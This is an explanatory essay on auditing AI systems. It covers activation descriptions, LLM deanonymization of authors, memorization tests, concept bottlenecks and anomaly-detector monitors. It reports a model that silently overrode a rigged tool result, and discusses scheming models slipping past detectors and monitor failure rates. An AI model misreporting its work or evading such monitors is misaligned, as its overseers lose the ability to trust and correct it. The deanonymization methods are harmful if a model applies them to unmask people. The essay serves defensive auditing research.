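Reward also plays a part. In an informal experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, one researcher found that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in an NLA's descriptions had no support in the text, but the reconstructor still relied on them. Replacing these false details with others of the same kind, such as one company's name with another's, lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.072. The larger drop came from changing all the specifics at once, since a single false claim hardly moves the rebuilt vector.

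The researcher then added a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appeared in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. Evidently, details can become more accurate without making reconstruction worse.

The experiment covered only one model, and most of the details were still wrong at the end. The check looks only for exact strings, so it accepts the right name in a false sentence and rejects a correct nickname. It also penalizes a name that the model correctly remembered from training if the name isn't in the text, even though an auditor looking for memorized data would want the description to include it.

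### What gives an author away

Sometimes the missing identifier is the author, whose name appears nowhere in the text. Writing style is nuisance when sorting documents by topic, but here it helps identify the author.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could name the writer of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. The model also named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

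Knowing who works on a topic explains only part of this. Given five keywords for each of 34 recent research papers and asked to name two people who work on the problem, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. It did so 53% of the time when given the title and abstract, and 76% of the time when given the full text and asked to name the author. But some texts contain easy clues. Among public peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the time when it didn't.

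To test how much Opus 5.5 relies on style to identify authors, the researchers had another model rewrite the texts to disguise their style. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers, so it must also identify many authors from content.

In one case, the model correctly identified a reviewer who had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", taken a specialist position on income and happiness, and used British spelling. According to the model's explanation, the specialist position left only a few candidates, and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of those. The bit count works the same way, with each clue reducing the number of people who fit.

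Questions could capture many of these clues. *I Am No One* (2026) had a language model read five texts by an author and describe their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in plain words. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined measurements of style with a language model's reasoning to identify who wrote news articles. So general question sets may miss style mostly because nobody has included questions about it.

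The reasons a model gives may leave out part of what it uses. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished column, and from film criticism and fiction, which she had never published. Its explanations were often nonsense. For example, it said it attributed a film review to her partly because effective altruists love the film, which she doubts.

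Desai and colleagues found that a web search supported about 96% of the checkable claims in such explanations. But a statement about a reviewer can be true without being what led the model to the name. A better test would turn the stated reasons into questions and check whether the answers alone identify the author.

### Names in the prompt and names in the weights

When a model produces someone's phone number, the number may have been in the prompt, or the model may have memorized it in training. An auditor can check the prompt with a simple text search. Memorized data is harder to find because it may not appear in the prompt or the activations until something causes the model to retrieve it.

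Authorship tests provide indirect evidence about what the weights contain. The ICML reviews were never public, so Fable 5.2 could not have memorized who wrote them and must have connected each review with what it had learned about the reviewer elsewhere. Piper also found that identification depends on such knowledge. Opus 4.7 failed to identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names, though it did guess other members of their social circle. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that one of its journalists repeated her test with part of his 2019 book, though the book may have been in the model's training data.

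A direct question can give a rough idea of what a model has learned about a person, which is useful because outsiders can't search the training data of frontier models. Desai and colleagues gave models only a name or username and asked how familiar it was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Opus 5.5 on Reddit, familiarity predicted which accounts it could identify with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how much the person had posted. But familiarity with a person doesn't show that the model has memorized any particular text or fact.

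The researchers also gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it imitate the Reddit user. Opus then tried to identify the user from its own imitations. It succeeded for 74 of 166 accounts that it had rated familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of 149 accounts that it had neither rated familiar nor identified. Since the model saw nothing the users had written, the imitations must have drawn on its weights. But only Opus judged them, so other readers might not notice any resemblance to the real users.

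An auditor can test whether a model has memorized a string by supplying the text that came before it and checking whether the model produces the string. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a related attack that extracts "canary" strings by predicting how seeded phrases continue.

The bit count indicates how convincing a match is. A phone number of ten random digits contains 33.2 bits, so a model that had never seen it would guess it once in 10 billion attempts. If the first six digits are easy to guess, the last four leave 13.3 bits, or one chance in 10,000. An auditor who tried 1,000 times would then have almost a 10% chance of a match by luck.

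A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. An auditor who tested only the lowest setting would have badly underestimated how much the model knew. Reading the activations isn't a reliable substitute, because activation oracles usually failed to recover facts that a model had learned in training about invented people.

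### A merit for privacy and a failure for an auditor

Suppose a hospital wants to let outside researchers sort its notes by subject. If it shares only yes/no answers to general questions about the notes, the researchers can't read patients' names from the answers. If it shares an opaque embedding instead, it would need some further protection.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect information the user specifies, such as names, by adding noise to embeddings. The system compares the embeddings of sentences with and without the specified words, learns which entries differ most, and adds most of the noise to those entries. The paper reports less leakage and better performance on ordinary tasks than with two earlier ways of adding noise.

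But leaving out names doesn't make the answers anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender together identify 87% of Americans. In the paper's own test, AI agents with web access received summaries of what 338 people had written on the forum Hacker News, without names, usernames or personal links. The agents correctly identified 67% of the people, and 90% of the identifications they made were right. These people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than most. Still, if a question set includes many questions about a person's life, the answers could identify that person even without a name.

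The hospital would also have to round its answers, because an attacker with enough graded scores can work out the embedding itself and could then try to reconstruct the text.

For an auditor investigating a leak at the same hospital, the missing names are a serious loss. The answers might show that the leaked notes concerned cancer patients but not which patients to warn. If the auditor still has the notes, an exact search will find a known name or record number more reliably than a language model answering questions. If the auditor knows only what kind of information to look for, a request to list every person mentioned should find names the auditor couldn't have searched for, as well as misspelled ones.

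If the hospital has kept only opaque embeddings, the auditor can embed the leaked note with the same encoder and look for an identical vector. This works because different texts almost never share an embedding. An auditor without a copy of the leaked note would have to try inversion, which means reconstructing text from the embeddings and works best on short texts.

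## What each view implies for auditing AI systems

Someone who audits an AI system has to decide what information to keep before knowing whether they will be like the hospital's researchers, who were better off without patients' names, or like its auditor, who needed them.

If what the questions miss is nuisance, the auditor should base every verdict, such as whether a transcript shows deception, only on the answers, and put spare effort into writing better questions. If it may matter, the auditor should also keep the embeddings or activations and monitor them with probes or anomaly detectors, even when nobody can explain what set off an alarm. A compromise is to base each decision on both the answers and some numerical features that have no description in words.

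### Forcing every decision through the answers

The strict design is a concept bottleneck model, like those trained on Waterbirds. A person can see which concepts led to a decision, correct a wrong score and check whether the decision changes. An auditor can build a similar tool for judging transcripts, using answers to questions instead of concepts. People can then see which answers led to the auditor's verdict, but the audited model still computes with its whole activation.

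A bottleneck can also look strict without constraining anything. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent image models compute their concept scores as W₁e, where e is the image's embedding and W₁ is a matrix, and then their class scores as W₂(W₁e). Since W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, the model is a single linear classifier on the embedding. With enough concepts, training can reach almost any such classifier, whatever the concepts are called. On a dataset with 100 classes, such models classified more than 85% of pictures correctly even when the "concepts" were random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law.

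Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step before the concept scores, which stops the two matrices from merging. An auditor can apply their test to any question set by replacing the questions with meaningless ones. If the verdicts stay almost as accurate, the accuracy did not come from the meaning of the questions.

A truly strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on two image datasets. They kept only 22 of 112 concepts for telling apart 200 bird species, and 9 of 85 for telling apart 50 kinds of animal. A strict model's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 47.9% on the birds and from 92.3% to 68.2% on the animals.

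### Adding an unnamed channel

Marcou and colleagues' remedy is a residual channel, a set of 20 unnamed variables that the model learns. The final layer receives these variables along with the concepts. The table shows accuracy with the shortened lists.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Bottleneck with residual channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |
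| Ordinary classifier without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

With the residual channel, the model is as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as an ordinary classifier. On the animals, it also beats a classifier given the true values of all nine concepts, so the unnamed variables must contain useful information that the nine concepts lack. On the birds, much of the strict model's error comes from predicting the concepts incorrectly, since using the true values of the same 22 concepts would give 84.9% accuracy.

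The drawback is that an unnamed channel can make corrections useless. Suppose a person changes "has red wings" from no to yes, but the residual variables still fit the old answer. The decision may then stay the same. To prevent this, the model estimates how the concepts and the residual variables vary together, and a correction to one shifts the others. For a single concept c and a single residual variable r, the shift in the expected score is

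Δr = (covariance of r and c / variance of c) × Δc

If the covariance is 0.5, the variance is 1 and the correction raises the concept's score by 2, then the residual variable's score rises by 1. Training also penalizes the model for choosing the wrong class when all the concepts have their true values.

The penalty matters most when the channel is large. With 500 residual variables and no penalty, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy, even though the model predicted the concepts about as well as before. An auditor who checked only the concept scores would have approved a model whose readable part hardly affected its decisions. With the penalty, corrections worked about as well for 500 variables as for 20, and correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%.

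The residual variables remain unreadable. Marcou and colleagues suggest looking at which concepts each one varies with, but the pattern changes from picture to picture, and they leave the question to future work. Their results also don't show how much of the recovered accuracy comes from nuisance. The channel probably relearns many of the deleted concepts, but it could also record photo backgrounds, and the test pictures came from the same datasets as the training pictures.

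### Looking for anomalies without naming them

An anomaly detector can in principle catch a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, because it needs only examples of normal behaviour, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of what it is supposed to find.

The most ambitious version is a 2022 theoretical proposal by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In its example, an AI predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the training data, the cameras show the diamond because it is there, but on a new input they might show it because a robber has tampered with them. ARC wants to explain how the model computes its normal predictions, then test whether the same explanation accounts for the new one. This method would flag inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if they look normal to an ordinary outlier detector.

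ARC did not yet have a satisfactory definition of "explanation", and *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, still describes finding such explanations as the core of its research. A former ARC researcher raises two further problems in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. First, the detector may flag harmless new behavior, for instance if the AI saves the diamond with nanobots that never appeared in training. Second, a scheming model, which behaves well only because this helps it gain power later, might betray its developers for the same reason it used to obey them. A detector that defined the normal reason broadly enough to ignore the nanobots might also ignore the betrayal.

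Detectors that researchers can build today mostly measure how far an activation lies from normal ones. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance d, where h is the activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal activations:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This measures the deviation in each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction so, unlike FVE, it gives weight to a rare but strong feature. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction moved a text's embedding by about 32 standard deviations in one of 1,000 directions. If the embeddings roughly follow a bell curve, a normal text has a squared distance of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The instruction would raise the squared distance to about 2,000. The faint feature in the same example would add only 0.4, so the detector would miss it.

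In an early test, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and an anomaly detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUC of 0.94. But all the normal prompts contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without that name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested their detectors on names that had not appeared among the normal examples. On all but one dataset, a standard detector did no better than before, and on many it did much worse. No detector worked across all models and tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, average AUCs on subjects other than arithmetic were all below 0.8.

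In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether anomaly detection improves a classifier trained on known harms. They tested the classifier on seven kinds of failure left out of its training data, including jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and scheming. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of anomaly, raised this to 44.8%. The detection rate rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code.

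The combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. When the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the normal examples, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the detector still caught 44.8% of the failures. An auditor can correct an anomaly detector by adding normal examples, even though it has no answers to correct.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors of harmful text without using harmful examples. For each of six language models, they collected activations from about 206,000 safe examples, expressed them as sparse autoencoder features and sorted them into clusters. Their simplest method scores a new text by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features most often active on safe texts. On the five larger models, its AUCs ranged from 0.86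 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labelled harmful examples. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe texts, the method caught 26% to 68% of the harmful ones, while the probe caught more than 90%.

The method did much worse when the test included two kinds of harmless text missing from the safe examples. Its AUC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and below 0.5 for three of the six models, meaning that harmless texts usually looked more anomalous than harmful ones. Chen and colleagues then adjusted the scores separately for each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful texts and 1% of the new harmless ones. This raised every AUC to at least 0.96. But the adjustment requires the auditor to have examples of harm, and a new kind of harm could go unnoticed if it fell into a cluster that the adjustment treats as harmless.

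Chen and colleagues also analysed how much safe data the method needs. For n safe texts in K clusters of similar size, with at most s varying features in each, the sampling error shrinks roughly as √(Ks/n) and depends only logarithmically on the total number of features. This explains why the method can learn what safe texts look like, but it doesn't show that harmful texts look different. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, picks up odd framing and structure more reliably than harmful meaning.

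### What an unnamed alarm costs

Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million cases, this gives:

- true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are real: 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

The auditor would have to investigate about 112 alarms for each harmful case found. Test results can hide this problem because test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful cases. If 1 case in 10 were harmful, the same detector would give 90,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct.

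Current detectors can do much worse than the one in this example. Chen and colleagues' simplest method caught 46% of harmful texts on Llama 3 8B at a 5% false-alarm rate. If 1 case in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 in 1,100 of its alarms would be real. Unfamiliar material can add more false alarms. If 1% of the million cases were harmless conversations in Swahili, Feng and colleagues' original detector would flag about 9,840 of those 10,000, nearly doubling the number of false alarms.

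Auditors can dismiss a false alarm more easily when it comes with a description in words. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness in 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the NLA descriptions flagged two. The researchers read both and found that the users were designing evaluations, which explained why the descriptions mentioned evaluations.

An auditor can add a similar check to an unnamed alarm by having a language model answer questions about each flagged case. Suppose the check confirms 80% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, and that its errors are independent of the detector's. Each stage multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by the ratio of its two rates:

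(1 / 9,999) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 0.144

That leaves 72 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one in eight alarms is real. The language model reads about 10,000 cases instead of a million.

The calculation is very different if questions miss the harmful content. Suppose none of the 90 harmful cases has a sign that the language model can recognize. The check would then confirm them no more often than it confirms false alarms, leaving four or five harmful cases among about 500 harmless ones. The share of alarms that were real would still be 0.9%, but the auditor would have lost about 95% of the harmful cases that the detector found.

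When a check in words fails, the auditor should therefore lower the alarm's priority but not dismiss it. The auditor can group the remaining alarms by how similar their activations are and investigate a few from each group. Chen and colleagues found that harmful texts and unfamiliar harmless texts each gathered in a few clusters, and mostly in different ones, so alarms in the same group may well share a cause. After finding the cause, the auditor can add a question about it or, if it is harmless, add examples of it to the normal data.

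### How developers audit now

Recent audits at Anthropic combine the two approaches. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in the alignment assessment. An attribution graph estimates how much each of a model's internal features contributed to a particular output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used NLAs in the same audit, recommend using open descriptions to suggest hypotheses and other, often more resource-intensive, methods to test them. In one case, automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

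The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had noticed the discrepancy between its answer and the tool's result, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the idea that Opus relied on its own result. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Opus read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. In other cases, the researchers tested descriptions by changing the prompt or searching the training data.

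The order matters because a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks an activation oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess yes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a description that mentions Russian without prompting.

Open description is slow. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose where to look. An anomaly detector could help them choose because it needs only a short calculation for each activation. False alarms would also matter less in this role, since each would lead to one unnecessary description rather than a full investigation.

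### A procedure both sides could accept

Both sides should be able to accept a test with known answers, in which one team plants signals in a model and in a collection of texts, and a second team audits both without knowing what the signals are. The signals should include some that the question set covers, some that it could cover but doesn't, such as a memorized phone number, and some that may be hard to describe, such as a backdoor. The first team should also add harmless artifacts, such as a change of language, because otherwise a tool that flagged everything unusual would look better than it is.

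ARC suggests making backdoor tests harder by having the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses the backdoor. The same rule would stop auditors from tuning their tools to the planted signals. Some test models already exist, including an open replication of the model from the planted-aim audit and a varied set of dishonest models, both listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

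The auditors would then compare tools at the same false-alarm rate: the question set alone, the question set with activations, an anomaly detector, and a capable model that reads only the transcript. Small tests would give imprecise estimates. If a tool finds 27 of 30 planted signals, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditors would need about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

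The auditor should next repeat the comparison under distribution shift, placing the same planted signals in a different setting, such as another language or subject. If the activations no longer outperform the question set, the auditor can use the strict design for that task. If they still do, the auditor should keep the activations and try to describe the missing signal in words. The auditor should report AUCs as well as results at the original threshold, because that threshold may not suit the new data.

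Planted signals may not resemble the harms that arise in real models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises a similar concern about a proposal from Google DeepMind's interpretability team to judge tools by their results on measurable stand-in tasks. The review mostly supports the proposal but objects that it includes no way to notice if a task stopped tracking safety. One safeguard is to add real failures to the test as they are found. The mistranslated training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian would make a good case, as long as the auditors had not heard of it.

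The audit report should list the known gaps in the question set, with the results that show them. An entry might read: "The questions record whether a text contains a phone number, but not which one. They identified none of 40 planted numbers, and an exact search found all 40." The report should also state how many anomaly alarms remain unexplained and how the auditors chose which alarms to investigate. Readers who hold the nuisance view can then discount the unexplained alarms, while others can ask the auditors to investigate more of them.
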